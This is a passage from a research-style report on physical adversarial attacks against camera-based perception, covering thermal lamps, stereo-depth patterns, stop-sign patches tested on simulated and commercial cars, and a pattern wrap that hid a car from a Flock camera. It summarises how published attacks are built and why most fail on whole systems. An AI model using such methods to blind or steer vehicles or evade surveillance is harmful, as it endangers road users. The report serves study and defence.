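| FLIR Boson | 100 | at least 55.1 |
| InfiRay T2S | 93 to 100 | at least 91.8 |
| XK-C130 | 43 to 78 | at least 83.6 |

The 100 per cent figure for the Boson came from a nighttime crossing test in which the researchers had set the camera to fall back on plain scaling, imitating a scene with widely varying temperatures. In three public collections of thermal images, between 19 and 61 per cent of scenes would trigger the fallback at a typical setting, so the attack would not work everywhere. Creating a false pedestrian requires the attacker to get much closer. The lamp was half a metre from two of the cameras and 3 metres from the Boson, which would be hard to arrange unless the car had stopped, perhaps at a traffic light.

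The lamp can also create a false pedestrian through reflections inside the lens. This worked well on a stationary Boson from 1 to 2 metres away. On a slowly moving robot vehicle, the success rate was 76 per cent against Faster R-CNN but only 28 and 24 per cent against two YOLO models.

### Repeating patterns and stereo cameras

A stereo camera has two lenses side by side and estimates distance from how far an object shifts between the two images:

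distance = *f* × *B* / *d*

Here *f* is the focal length in pixels, *B* is the gap between the lenses and *d* is the shift in pixels. Software finds *d* by comparing small areas of the two images and choosing the shift that matches best. On regular stripes, several shifts match almost equally well. Suppose *f* × *B* is 100 and the correct shift is 10 pixels, which puts the object at 10 metres. If the stripes repeat every 4 pixels, shifts of 6 and 14 pixels also look plausible, and they would put the object at 16.7 and 7.1 metres.

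In *Illusion of Depth*, Bhupathiraju, Ishizue and colleagues (2026) showed that an attacker can use such patterns to control the estimated distance of a real obstacle. On the ZED2, a commercial stereo camera, they made obstacles appear up to 20 metres farther away or 12 metres closer. They also tested an Intel RealSense D435, two conventional matching algorithms, three neural networks and a model that combines stereo images with lidar. In a real driving test, a half-second attack was enough to trigger emergency braking in a popular autonomous-driving framework. They ran their tests at speeds of up to 40 kilometres an hour in the CARLA driving simulator.

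A University of Florida team projected a checkerboard-like pattern onto the back of a vehicle, and the system behind it judged part of that vehicle to be too close (*Simple visual patterns can trick AI-powered vehicles and robots, UF research finds*, 2026). The attack requires no access to the camera and no machine learning, and a small pattern can be enough. Sara Rampazzi, who led the research, points out that regular structures such as fences can cause the same error without an attacker.

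Repeating patterns don't always distort the depth estimate, though. *DepthVanish* (2025) reports that a plain repeating patch 7 metres away produced an estimate of 7.1 metres. Stripes make a wrong match between the two camera images plausible, but something else has to cause the system to choose it. Bhupathiraju and colleagues trace the weakness to the way stereo cameras divide the scene into pixels and calibrate the two images, which may be the cause.

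*DoubleStar* (2021), an earlier attack, exploits another weakness in stereo matching by shining two bright lights at the camera. According to the paper, the software can match one light in the left image with the other light in the right image, and so report a nearby obstacle that does not exist.

### Why a more robust detector may not help

Adversarial training and certified defences prepare a detector for changes within a stated limit. A lamp or laser can change the whole image by far more than that, and if the light turns the pixels showing a pedestrian completely white, they no longer contain any information the detector could use to find that person. In the stereo attack, the detector can draw a correct box around the car ahead while the depth software places that car 12 metres too close, so a test of the detector's average precision would not reveal the error.

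Training can still make some difference. In the thermal study by Bhupathiraju and colleagues, YOLOv8 lost accuracy more gradually than YOLOv5 and Faster R-CNN as the lamp got hotter, possibly because its training had included changes in brightness and contrast. Repairing the image before it reached the detector helped more. When the researchers modified the contrast step to ignore sudden peaks of heat, Faster R-CNN again found a pedestrian beside the lamp in 96 to 100 per cent of images. They tested this repair with their own lamp, not against an attacker who had adapted to it.

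Domeke and colleagues tried a similar repair for pulsed light, a filter that discards any exposure inconsistent with the others. It detected the corrupted exposure in all 756 simulated night-time cases and cut the median brightness error from 60.5 to 12.6 per cent. But they corrupted only the longest exposure, and their unoptimised program added 109 milliseconds per image, more than three times the 33 milliseconds available at 30 images a second. A company that buys its cameras may also be unable to install such a filter, because manufacturers usually keep the camera software closed.

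### What a second sensor can and cannot do

A pulsing lamp that blinds a camera doesn't affect radar or lidar, so either could still detect a pedestrian in the road. A second sensor can also expose a false object. *Seeing is Deceiving* (2025) describes an attack in which mirrors made a lidar report a vehicle that wasn't there. A thermal camera pointed at the same spot detected no heat source.

When sensors disagree, a car must decide which to trust. If it brakes whenever any sensor reports an obstacle, an attacker can stop it by fooling one sensor, but requiring two sensors to agree lets an attacker hide an obstacle by blinding one. *Seeing is Deceiving* notes that even without an attacker, a car would ignore real obstacles in the dark if it discarded lidar detections its camera could not confirm.

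Combining the sensors inside one neural network does not remove this problem. Bhupathiraju and colleagues took paired thermal and visible-light images and added artefacts only to the thermal ones. False pedestrians from lens reflections fooled two combined models in up to 98.0 and 91.1 per cent of cases. One of the models, DAMSDet, gives priority to thermal features on the assumption that ordinary cameras do badly in poor light. *Can Autonomous Vehicles Keep Their Cool?* (2026) warns of the same weakness in any system that simply relies on the thermal camera when the visible image is dark. The second camera helped against marks left by calibration, which fooled the combined models in at most 56.4 and 69.7 per cent of cases, compared with peak rates of 93.9 per cent or more for thermal images alone.

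If a car loses its camera, radar and lidar may not recover the colour of a traffic light, the text on a sign or the position of lane markings. Domeke and colleagues recommend monitoring the health of each sensor so that the system can give less weight to a faulty one. They add that a corrupted video stream can remain technically valid and trigger no fault warning, so the system may keep relying on it.

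## Tests on complete driving systems and commercial cars

A detector's error usually has to pass through three more stages of software before it can cause a crash. A tracker keeps a running list of objects and their positions. A planner uses that list to choose a path and a speed, and a controller converts the plan into steering, throttle and brake commands. Hiding a stop sign from the detector makes the car run the sign only if the sign is also missing from the tracker's list when the car must start braking to stop in time.

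Trackers are designed to tolerate missed detections. One setting in Apollo, the driving software of the Chinese company Baidu, adds an object after four consecutive detections and drops it after six consecutive misses. Another published tracker drops an object only after 40. If a patch hides a sign in 70 per cent of images, independently from one image to the next, the probability that six given consecutive images are all misses is 0.7⁶ ≈ 0.12, so a run of six is likely to occur somewhere during an approach. For 40 images, the probability is 0.7⁴⁰, less than one in a million.

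A car's braking distance is *v*²/2*a*, where *v* is its speed and *a* its deceleration, so it grows with the square of the speed. Any delay in the software adds to the distance needed to stop.

| Speed | Gentle braking (3.4 m/s²) | Hard braking (6 m/s²) |
|---|---|---|
| 25 mph (40 km/h) | 18 m | 10 m |
| 30 mph (48 km/h) | 26 m | 15 m |
| 35 mph (56 km/h) | 36 m | 20 m |

If the sign disappears only when the car is within its stopping distance, the car should already be braking. The attack therefore has to hide the sign from the point where the detector would normally first find it until the car can no longer stop in time.

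### Stop-sign attacks in a simulated car

Wang, Luo and colleagues (2023), in *Does Physical Adversarial Example Really Matter to Autonomous Driving?*, tested whether published attacks meet this condition. They used three attacks: RP2, in a version that adapts Eykholt and colleagues' stop-sign stickers to detectors, and two later attacks, SIB and FTE. They printed full-size signs, filmed them from the driving lane at distances from 45 to 4 metres, and measured how often each detector found the sign in each of nine distance ranges. Then they drove a simulated car towards a stop sign and randomly deleted its detections of the sign to match the measured rates. The car used a standard tracker, Apollo's planner and a speed controller from OpenPilot.

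The five combinations of attack and detector succeeded in 5.2 to 71.2 per cent of cases at the model level, with an average of about 45 per cent, but none worked at the system level. In ten runs at each of 25, 30 and 35 mph, the car never crossed the stop line, because the tracker always had the sign on its list before the car reached its braking distance. Under the SIB attack, for instance, YOLOv3 still detected the altered sign in 90.4 per cent of images at 15 to 20 metres, just before a car travelling at 30 mph has to brake.

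The highest score, 71.2 per cent for RP2 against YOLOv2, looks much weaker when split by distance.

| Distance | 4–5 m | 5–10 m | 10–15 m | 15–20 m | 20–45 m |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary sign detected (%) | 100 | 100 | 71.3 | 31.3 | 0 |
| Altered sign detected (%) | 58.2 | 90.0 | 76.2 | 34.6 | 0 to 0.1 |

The 71.2 per cent is the average share of misses over all nine ranges. Five of those ranges lie beyond 20 metres, where YOLOv2 couldn't find an ordinary sign either, and they account for more than three-quarters of that average. Between 10 and 20 metres, the detector found the altered sign slightly more often than the ordinary one.

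The simulation probably understates the danger in one respect, because it deleted each detection independently. A detector that misses a sign in one image will often miss it in the next, nearly identical image, and long runs of misses cause the tracker to drop the sign from its list.

### An attack designed around the braking distance

Wang and colleagues then redesigned the attacks. Earlier attacks had trained the pattern equally on signs of all sizes, but a car's camera records more images of small, distant signs than of large, close ones. A sign's width in the image is inversely proportional to its distance, so at constant speed the number of images showing it at width *s* is proportional to 1/*s*². Suppose a sign is 30 pixels wide at 40 metres, and a car at 25 mph records 20 images a second. The sign grows from 30 to 60 pixels over the first 20 metres, or about 36 images, from 60 to 120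 pixels over the next 10 metres, or 18 images, and from 120 to 240 pixels over the next 5 metres, or 9 images. Training on all these widths equally would devote 57 per cent of the training to the last stage, which supplies 14 per cent of the images and comes too late to matter.

The new method, SysAdv, samples sign sizes in the proportions found in real driving and leaves out distances at which the car can no longer stop or the detector can't yet find the sign. Within the remaining range, it raised RP2's success rate against YOLOv2 from 33.1 to 84.6 per cent. The table shows how often the SysAdv attacks made the car run the stop sign, at speeds where it always stopped for an ordinary one. With the original attacks, the car never ran the sign.

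| Speed | RP2, YOLOv2 (%) | FTE, YOLOv3 (%) | FTE, YOLOv5 (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 25 mph | 100 | 40 | 10 |
| 30 mph | – | 100 | 80 |
| 35 mph | – | – | 100 |

The average is 72 per cent, which the paper reports as an increase of "around 70%". Correcting only the sizes gave 20 per cent and correcting only the range gave 28 per cent, so the attack needed both changes. Each figure comes from ten runs. The 10 per cent for YOLOv5 is therefore a single violation, and it occurred only after the researchers added a smoothness term. FTE works best when the sign is far away and small in the image, so it did better at higher speeds, when the car has to brake at a greater distance from the sign.

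Higher speed also leaves a defence less time to react. *AdROD* (2026) tested a SysAdv patch in the CARLA simulator against a defence that reacts only after the tracked sign has been missing for several images. The paper reports that this delay uses up more of the braking distance at high speed. At 35 mph, a car would travel almost 8 metres during a wait of ten images at 20 images a second.

The original attacks were sometimes effective. When Wang and colleagues varied the tracker and the brakes, the original FTE attack on YOLOv5 at 35 mph caused violations in up to half the runs with gentle braking, but in none with hard braking. Its average violation rate across all these settings was 18 per cent, compared with 98 per cent for the redesigned version. An adversarial T-shirt from an earlier study led to collisions with a pedestrian in 47 per cent of simulated runs before the redesign and 82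 per cent after it. These tests did not include a plain shirt for comparison, so some of the collisions may have had nothing to do with the pattern.

All of these attacks were white-box, so the stop sign result shows only that a high model-level score doesn't establish a danger on the road. It doesn't show that cars are safe, because the same researchers went from causing no violations to causing them in most tests by changing how they trained the pattern.

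### Four commercial cars

Manufacturers keep their detectors and trackers secret, so a simulation can't show how a product would respond. Wang, Xie and colleagues (2024) tested the same three hiding attacks on four car models from 2023 and 2024. Their paper, *Revisiting Physical-World Adversarial Attack on Traffic Sign Recognition*, appeared at NDSS, a computer security conference, in February 2025. It names five candidates (Tesla Model 3, Toyota Camry, Nissan Sentra, Mazda CX-30 and Hyundai Tucson) but, by agreement with the manufacturers, doesn't reveal which four were tested or which result belongs to which car.

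The researchers built each attack on two surrogate models, YOLOv5 and Faster R-CNN, which gave six altered versions of each sign. Two of the cars could recognise stop signs and three could recognise 25 mph speed limit signs, including one car that could recognise both. Testing six versions on each of these five recognition functions gave 30 combinations. They drove each car past each sign three times at 5 mph, on the roof of a car park on sunny afternoons. An attack counted as successful if the dashboard didn't show the sign when the driver needed it.

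Of the 30 combinations, 28 failed in all three runs and two succeeded in all three, for an overall success rate of 6.67 per cent. The original papers had reported an average of 51.6 per cent against models that the attacker had not used to build the pattern. FTE had the highest reported rate, at 89.8 per cent, and its inventors had also reported success against an unnamed commercial car, but it failed against all four cars in these tests.

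Both successful attacks, RP2 built on Faster R-CNN and SIB built on YOLOv5, were against the stop-sign function of the same car, C2. The papers that introduced them had reported transfer rates of only 18.9 and 46.1 per cent, so C2's stop-sign function was easier to attack than the academic models. C2 recognised every altered speed-limit sign.

Three runs are too few to judge any one combination. An attack that works 60 per cent of the time would still fail in all three runs in about 6 per cent of tests. The low overall success rate is more reliable because it is based on 90 runs, 84 of which failed. Earlier studies of commercial cars had tested a single model and run each attack once.

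The failures may also be partly due to differences between the original attacks and the copies used in the tests. None of the inventors had released their code, so Wang and colleagues rebuilt all three attacks. On the original target models, the copy of SIB beat its published success rate, and the other two came within three percentage points of theirs. Wang and colleagues estimate that their results represent at least 33.2 per cent of the sign-recognition systems sold in the United States in 2023. That estimate is generous, because it counts every car sold by all five candidate brands, although the researchers tested only one model from each of four.

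### Signs that stay in memory

One possible reason for the failures is that some cars store a sign's type and position. To test this, the researchers showed an ordinary sign to a parked car for one or three seconds, removed it, waited for up to a minute and then drove past the empty spot. In every trial, three of the four cars (C2, C3 and C4) still responded as if the sign were there. They dropped the stored sign only after passing its position, whereas an ordinary tracker would have dropped it within about three seconds.

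This memory makes hiding harder, because one successful detection at any point in the approach is enough to store the sign. It makes inventing a sign easier for the same reason. To see how much, divide the approach into *k* moments at which the system could store a sign, and suppose the attack succeeds at each with probability *p*, independently of the others. A hiding attack has to succeed every time:

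P(sign stays hidden) = *p*ᵏ

An appearing attack fails only if it fails every time, which has probability (1 − *p*)ᵏ, so:

P(false sign is stored) = 1 − (1 − *p*)ᵏ

A car at 25 mph covers 30 metres in 2.7 seconds. If the system needs a quarter of a second to store a sign, it plausibly has about ten opportunities to do so. A hiding attack must work every time, so one with a 90 per cent chance of working at each opportunity succeeds in 0.9¹⁰ ≈ 35 per cent of approaches. An appearing attack with only a 10 per cent chance at each opportunity succeeds in 1 − 0.9¹⁰ ≈ 65 per cent of approaches, because it needs to work just once.

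Assuming independence exaggerates the effect, since consecutive images are alike. If the outcome were the same at every moment of an approach, the rates would stay at 90 and 10 per cent. Real cases probably lie between these two extremes. Success rates also vary with distance, so Wang and colleagues took a separate rate for each distance range, raised it to the power of the number of moments in that range, and multiplied the results. They applied this method to white-box tests of the three hiding attacks on published detectors, averaging over speeds of 25 to 35 mph and storage times of up to one second.

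| Hiding attack | Average success per image (%) | Estimated success with memory (%) |
|---|---|---|
| RP2 | 56.8 | 6.6 |
| SIB | 87.1 | 45.1 |
| FTE | 47.5 | 5.2 |

The appearing version of the SIB attack succeeded in only about a third as many images as the hiding version, but with memory its estimated success rate was 87.6 per cent.

Memory alone can't explain the results on the car park roof. C1, which has no memory, recognised all six altered stop signs, and the only car that any attack defeated was C2, which does have memory. Poor transfer of the attacks from the surrogate models to the cars' own detectors probably explains much of the pattern.

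The low speed of the test also matters because an attack has to keep working for longer. At 5 mph, a car takes about 22 seconds to cover the 50 metres from its starting point to the sign, compared with 4.5 seconds at 25 mph. If a car needed a full second to store a sign, an attack that worked 90 per cent of the time would have to succeed 22 times in a row at 5 mph, with a roughly 10 per cent chance of doing so. At 25 mph it would have to succeed about four times, with a roughly 66 per cent chance. Some attacks that failed at 5 mph might therefore work in traffic, unless motion blur or the shorter viewing time weakened them.

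### Invented signs on production cars

The commercial test covered only hiding attacks, which memory makes harder. In *T2I-Based Physical-World Appearance Attack against Traffic Sign Recognition Systems in Autonomous Driving*, Ma, Wang and colleagues (2025) tried to make cars from two leading brands detect signs that were not there. Their method, DiffSign, uses an image generator to produce pictures that look like logos or graffiti but that a detector takes for a road sign. They placed the pictures in front of the car or to one side, and drove past ten times in each arrangement. One car displayed a 5 km/h speed limit and the other a "Children Crossing" sign. The overall success rate was 97 per cent, without access to the cars' software.

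That result differs sharply from the 6.67 per cent and is consistent with the expected effect of memory. But the two studies also used different cars and signs, and one used a newer method of making the pattern, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of memory. People were less easily deceived than the detectors. In a survey of 121 participants, 21 per cent thought that a DiffSign picture contained the real sign, and 41 per cent thought it was something they might come across in daily life.

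Both studies of commercial cars recorded what appeared on a display but did not measure whether the car braked or changed speed. A false speed limit is a nuisance if the car only informs the driver, but it could cause sudden braking on a motorway if the car adjusts its own speed.

Ma and colleagues tested their false stop sign in a driving simulator. The car stopped needlessly in all ten runs, compared with none for three older appearing attacks. The older patterns fooled the detector only at close range. In a separate outdoor comparison, YOLOv3 recognised one of them from about 15 metres and the DiffSign picture from 30. A false sign therefore has to fool the detector early enough for the car to react, a condition the formula for memory leaves out.

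### End-to-end driving models

End-to-end models output either control commands or a series of points for the car to follow, with no separate list of objects for a tracker to maintain. Conventional software often surrounds the network, though, and can block an attack.

Wong, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Attacking Autonomous Driving Agents with Adversarial Machine Learning*, used patches to attack three complete driving systems, TCP, NEAT and Rails, in the CARLA simulator. The tests were closed-loop, meaning that each action of the car changed what its camera saw next. Patches designed to stop the car worked on all three systems. Patches designed to steer TCP or NEAT out of its lane or past a turn changed the network's predicted direction but not the car's path.

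TCP and NEAT both have a rule that replaces the network's direction with one based on GPS if the two differ too much. When Wong and colleagues disabled this rule in TCP, the car left its lane. NEAT still made its turn without the rule, probably because its steering controller converts the predicted points into gradual corrections. In at least 30 per cent of locations in the simulated town, the GPS rule alone made steering attacks on TCP impossible. No equivalent rule overrides a needless stop, since stopping is normally the safe choice.

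TCP was less resistant to an attacker who could respond to its movements. *Beyond Crash* (Sun, Li and colleagues, 2026) presents JackZebra, an attack in which a car with a screen on its back drives about 12 metres ahead of the victim. A rear-facing camera measures how the victim responds, and a program switches between patches designed to steer the victim by different amounts. The attacker aims to lead the victim to a chosen destination without a crash. In CARLA, the attack worked on 34 of 39 routes against TCP and on the same number against SimLingo, a driving model built on a language model. It succeeded less often as the number of junctions rose from one to three.

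The constant correction may explain the difference from the fixed patches, but Sun and colleagues also used other roads and a different version of TCP. They report no runs in which the lead car showed a blank screen, so it's unclear how often the victim would have followed it anyway. The attack was less reliable in heavy rain and when low sun glared off the lead car.

Results from closed-loop tests can be erratic. The 99 per cent drop in driving score that Sahu and colleagues reported came from a single route of 1,130 metres. Blurring every image reduced Transfuser's score from 100 to 0.13, and blurring about two images a second reduced it to 36. But the most severe stripes, applied to every fourth image, left its score at 100, while the mildest stripes at the same rate reduced it to 13. Interfuser scored 100 in three of the nine tests with stripes but only 74 without any attack, because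 it drove so cautiously that it ran out of time. A single collision with another vehicle reduces a perfect score to 60, so many of these differences could be due to one or two chance events. Interfuser generally lost less than Transfuser. Sahu and colleagues attribute this to a safety controller that limits Interfuser's actions.

*Off the Rails* (2026) tested printed-style patches on four planners that generate possible paths and then score them. On one recorded drive, a patch raised the collision rate of two planners from 16.7 to 33.3 per cent, while a random texture had no effect. Those percentages would fit a rise from two to four collisions in twelve cases. Stronger evidence comes from tests of the DiffusionDrive planner over many recordings, in which the share of cases where the car came dangerously close to a collision rose from 4.9 to 22.8 per cent.

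### Small vehicles

Physical closed-loop tests mostly use model cars, which can crash without hurting anyone. Sun and colleagues fitted a phone to the back of one small car and had TCP steer another behind it, with instructions to drive straight on, in two indoor settings. In the first setting, the "left" patch turned the second car's steering by an average of 20.5 degrees to the left and the "right" patch by 13.1 degrees to the right, compared with 1.4 degrees without a patch. The test shows that the patches can steer a real vehicle through a real camera, but the cars didn't have to deal with junctions, traffic or a planned route.

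Nguyen, Lee and Husain (2026), in *Experimental Evaluation of Security Attacks on Self-Driving Car Platforms*, ran ten trials of each attack on small robot vehicles moving at 1 to 2 metres a second. Each trial had five seconds of normal driving, then eight seconds under attack. The network was built to steer along a track, not to detect objects. Projecting false lane lines on the floor changed the steering without slowing the software. Altering the camera images inside the vehicle's computer changed the steering more and also cut the number of images processed per second by 68.5 per cent.

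Much of that slowdown came from computing the attack on the vehicle's own processor, which an attacker outside the vehicle could not do. The alterations were also large, up to about 57 of the 255 brightness steps. The attack started from random noise and then moved each value by at most a tenth of the permitted amount, so most of the change to the image was noise rather than a calculated pattern.

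## Incident records and surveys of practitioners

Researchers staged all the attacks described so far. Outside their experiments, people have deceived image-recognition systems to commit fraud, avoid surveillance and perhaps protect aircraft, but there are few documented cases of anyone using an optimised pattern against a deployed object detector.

### Fraud and evasion in MITRE's catalogue

MITRE, a non-profit organisation that does research for the US government, publishes a catalogue of attacks on AI systems called ATLAS. MITRE labels each case study as either an exercise (usually a test by researchers) or an incident. Of the first 37 cases, added between 2020 and 2025, 11 are incidents, and none of those involved an object detector. Several, such as the theft of login details for language models, did not involve images.

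The closest incidents involved systems that recognise faces or logos. Starting in 2018, two people in China got past a tax office's face check by hijacking the camera input, then sent invoices from a shell company and collected $77 million. In California, a man put photographs of himself in wigs on forged driving licences and wore the same wigs in the selfies that an identity-checking service compared with the licences. He filed at least 180 false unemployment claims and received at least $3.4 million before going to prison. MITRE mentions no optimised pattern in either case.

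The third case resembles a hiding attack. In December 2022 the Norton Research Group reported altered brand logos in the logs of a commercial system that detects phishing websites, which imitate real sites to steal passwords. Criminals had apparently edited the logos by hand. The altered logos evaded the model that detects imitated brands, but other parts of the system still flagged the pages.

MITRE's own staff showed in an exercise on a face identification service that optimised patterns can work on commercial products. They used an ordinary account to find out which people the service could name, trained a substitute model on public data and optimised a patch against that model. The printed patch made the service identify a face as the wrong person.

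### A Toyota and a Flock camera

The clearest case of an optimised pattern tried on a surveillance product is from August 2026. Flock Safety, an Atlanta company, makes roadside cameras that photograph passing vehicles, read their number plates and record details such as make and colour. Axios' *Behind the massive blowback against Flock cameras* (2026) gives the company's figure of more than 120,000 cameras across the United States.

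Bill Swearingen, founder of the security firm SIXCYBER, spent about a year on the noRecognition project. TechSpot's *A cybersecurity researcher covered a Toyota in an AI-generated pattern* (2026) describes a model that learns by testing a pattern against detection software, then changing it and trying again if the software still identifies the object. Swearingen said he had run about 31 million tests and produced patterns that beat all 11 open-source detection programs he tried, including some used in systems associated with Flock.

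On 7 August, at the Def Con hacking conference in Las Vegas, he and the motoring channel Donut Media drove a wrapped 2009 Toyota Yaris past a Flock camera. "We proved it was effective," he told TechCrunch. The camera recorded the car, but its detection software logged nothing (Cluley, 2026, *An "invisible" car?*). The wrap left the number plate uncovered because obscuring a plate is illegal. Carscoops' *A Hacker Wrapped A Toyota* noted that this was a single test and that Donut Media had not yet released its video.

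In September, Carscoops' *You Can Hide From Flock's Cameras* (2026) gave a fuller account and reported a weaker result. The camera was more than 90 per cent confident that the unwrapped Yaris was a vehicle, and Swearingen said the camera saves a photograph only if its confidence is at least 75 per cent. With the pattern on the bodywork alone, the camera still detected the car, and at some moments the pattern seemed to have no effect. The camera failed to trigger only after the team had also covered the windows, which blocked the driver's view. The article does not make clear whether this was the Def Con run or a separate test.

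The result is real evidence against a commercial product, but it is hard to tell how much the pattern contributed. Covering the windows added more of the pattern but also hid a feature that makes a car recognisable. A test with plain vinyl over the whole car would have separated the two effects, but Carscoops does not mention one. If Swearingen is right about the threshold, it also made the attack easier, because the wrap had to lower the camera's confidence only from about 90 per cent to below 75, whereas many laboratory attacks have to push it below 50.

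The results from the 11 open-source programs are weaker evidence. Jalopnik's *How Camouflage Confuses Flock Cameras And Their Detection Algorithms* infers from Swearingen's results that the patterns can also fool Flock cameras and Axon body cameras, but a product can differ from the open model it is based on. In Fast Company Middle East's *AI security cameras are everywhere. Can these garments scramble them all?* (2026), Swearingen said he could beat any single model he had tested but was still looking for one pattern that works across many, which suggests that different patterns beat different programs.

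Neither Carscoops nor Cluley reports a response from Flock to the wrap, but Flock's chief executive, Garrett Langley, has responded to vandalism of the company's cameras. Anderson (2026), in *Amid intense backlash, people are vandalizing Flock surveillance cameras*, found local news reports of damaged Flock cameras in at least 36 states. Langley said that people who damage the cameras may not realise they are committing a felony, and that anyone with concerns should take them to their city council.

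### Protest, privacy and simpler sabotage

People who object to Flock cameras have sawn them down, shot them and covered them in paint. *Flock cameras are getting mobbed* (Brown, 2026) also reports that someone in Idaho rammed them with a truck. Anderson describes an equally simple but legal method, used by a man in Minnesota who tapes a sign to a roof rake and holds it in front of a camera. While he stands there, the camera misses every car, whatever detector it runs. Wrapping a whole car in an adversarial pattern costs far more, hides one car at best and makes that car conspicuous to everyone on the road.

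In 2023, protesters against driverless taxis in San Francisco stopped the cars by placing traffic cones on their bonnets. This interferes with the vehicle's sensing but requires no knowledge of machine learning.

Other privacy projects target the number plate. Carscoops describes a clear sticker, shown by the journalist Benn Jordan, that leaves a plate readable to people but confuses the software that reads the characters. The Blaze reports on a patterned frame meant to stop cameras from detecting the plate. A fashion designer has instead made shirts with plate-like patterns that are supposed to produce false readings. DeFlock The USA campaigns against the cameras, but its *Can a Shirt Really Confuse a Flock Camera?* (2026) warns readers not to rely on such shirts. The system may also check for a vehicle's shape, speed and position on the road, which a pedestrian wearing the shirt would not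 match.

### Tyres on bombers

In 2023 satellite photographs showed car tyres laid across the wings of Russian bombers. Some observers thought the tyres were meant to protect the aircraft from drones. In September 2024 Schuyler Moore, then chief technology officer of US Central Command, offered another explanation, that tyres on the wings make an aircraft harder for many computer-vision models to recognise.

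If that was the purpose, the tyres are a military hiding attack that anyone could carry out with scrap. But Moore's remark doesn't establish that any weapon missed its target because of them. Some missiles compare the view ahead with a stored picture of the target, and a change that disrupts that comparison might not fool an object detector.

### Errors without an attacker

Deployed systems also make mistakes when nobody is attacking them. In 2020 Burger King based an advertisement on a driver's video of a Tesla that had misidentified one of the restaurant's signs as a stop sign. An appearing attack has the same outcome.

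Flock's errors mostly concern number plates. Anderson cites a 2024 analysis by a California police department, which found that Flock had misread the plate in 71 per cent of the alerts it sent. Jalopnik is probably describing the same finding when it reports that the cameras read only 29 per cent of plates correctly, but that is a very different claim. Suppose the cameras read a million plates, 100 of which belong to wanted cars and produce correct alerts. If misreadings cause another 245 alerts, 71 per cent of all alerts are wrong, even though only about one plate in 4,000 causes a false alert.

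Some false alerts occur because police want the system to return partial matches. *On Flock License Plate Tracking Cameras* (Schneier on Security, 2026) describes a search for "34 DTM" that matched a plate reading "34 10 DTM". Flock explained that officers often have only part of a plate and want to see any possible match. With so many innocent errors, an operator would have little reason to suspect that someone had caused one deliberately.

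### Why few recorded incidents prove little

An attack enters a public record only if someone notices the error, recognises it as deliberate and publishes the finding. Suppose, for illustration, that people attacked detectors 200 times in a year, and that operators noticed one attack in ten, recognised one in ten of those as deliberate and published half of the attacks they recognised. Each attack would then have a 0.5 per cent chance of reaching the record, and the chance that none of the 200 reached it would be 0.995²⁰⁰, or about 37 per cent.

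Hiding attacks are especially likely to go unrecorded because a successful one leaves nothing in the detector's log. At Def Con, the only sign of success was a missing log entry, which the people watching knew about because they had driven the car past the camera themselves. The Norton researchers could find the altered logos because the rest of the phishing detection system had flagged the pages. Records of hiding attacks therefore over-represent those that partly failed.

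A crash would attract more attention than a missing log entry, but investigators would still have to look for the cause, and an attacker could have removed a poster or switched off a lamp before they arrived. Even if the car had saved its camera images, investigators might see only that the detector had missed a pedestrian in a garish shirt, which could also happen without an attack.

The small number of recorded incidents suggests that people are not routinely stopping cars on motorways with false signs, since drivers would complain and somebody would probably find the signs. Rare attacks, or attacks that only hide a person from a security camera, could continue for years without leaving such evidence.

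### What developers know and do

*Adversarial Machine Learning – Industry Perspectives* (Ram Shankar Siva Kumar and colleagues, 2020) is based on interviews with 28 organisations, from small businesses to large companies and government bodies. Of these, 25 said they lacked the right tools to secure their machine-learning systems. Many put their effort into familiar threats instead. One security analyst considered attacks on models futuristic compared with phishing and malware.

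Lukas Bieringer, Kathrin Grosse and colleagues interviewed 15 practitioners for a 2022 study of how developers think about adversarial attacks. The developers often confused these attacks with ordinary security problems, which suggests that a survey based only on whether companies "secure their AI" would overstate how prepared they are. The developers also considered security across the whole workflow, while most academic work examined a model on its own. They had good reason to take the broader view, since a tracker or a stored map can determine whether a detector's error matters.

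Grosse and colleagues followed this with a survey of 139 practitioners, published in 2023. Some respondents reported attacks on deployed systems. Organisations that had encountered threats, or thought themselves likely targets, had put more defences in place. This is a sensible use of a limited budget, but a company that has never noticed an attack has little reason to pay for monitoring, and without monitoring it is less likely to notice future attacks.

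Lack of knowledge is only part of the explanation. For a study published in 2023, Jaron Mink and colleagues interviewed 21 data scientists and engineers and found that they had trouble estimating their own risk and worked for organisations that rewarded other goals. An engineer who knows how adversarial patches work may still not be given time to test for them.

All of these studies covered machine learning in general. The samples were small or relied on volunteers, and people may be reluctant to admit to an attack on their employer. The results describe the industry between about 2020 and 2023 and should not be used as rates for companies that now build perception systems for cars or drones.

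### Do real attackers compute gradients?

In *"Real Attackers Don't Compute Gradients"*, Giovanni Apruzzese and colleagues (2022) drew on the phishing case, among others, to argue that criminals usually defeat machine-learning systems with simple tricks, and that researchers should therefore describe attackers in terms of costs and goals. Justin Gilmer and colleagues had similarly pointed out in 2018 that someone who wants cars to miss a stop sign can cover it or knock it down. The cases involving the wigs, the tyres and the roof rake all fit this argument.

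The noRecognition project fits the paper's title less well. The title is still literally true, because trial and error requires no gradients. But Swearingen's 31 million automated tests, which he ran from his home, are very different from editing a logo by hand.

People can use a pattern without computing it themselves. Fast Company Middle East reports that Swearingen sought $5,000 from the public to make patterned clothing and raised more than $40,000. His customers need no technical skill. He also used AI to build the model, generate the patterns and choose the best ones, so producing them may be starting to require less skill too.

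Grosse and colleagues tested the disagreement more directly in a survey of 271 practitioners, published in 2024. They compared the assumptions behind the six most studied types of attack with how companies use AI. Every type was possible in some real setting, but researchers often assumed the attacker had information that outsiders would rarely have. This supports a narrower criticism than the one in Apruzzese and colleagues' title. It suggests that researchers often assume too much access, but doesn't show whether attackers with that access would use optimisation.

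Developers can also use gradient attacks to test a detector, because these attacks can find weaknesses that manual attempts miss, but they do not cover the manual attempts themselves. A detector that withstands every change of up to 8 brightness levels may still fail to recognise an aircraft with tyres on its wings, which is a much larger change. A test based on what people have done so far would include cheap objects, tape and covered surfaces as well as optimised patterns.

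## What secure development guidance asks of developers

The UK's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) cites Grosse and colleagues' survey of 139 practitioners as evidence that many developers don't know how machine learning can fail under attack, or lack the tools to check. Since 2023, NCSC and other bodies have published several documents to address this. Most are voluntary, and all cover far more than object detectors.

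### The international guidelines

In November 2023 the UK National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) and the US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA), with agencies from 16 other countries, published *Guidelines for secure AI system development*. The guidelines have no legal force. They apply to all machine learning, but the agencies wrote them mainly for companies that use hosted models or access one through an online interface, so a detector built into a car is not a typical case.

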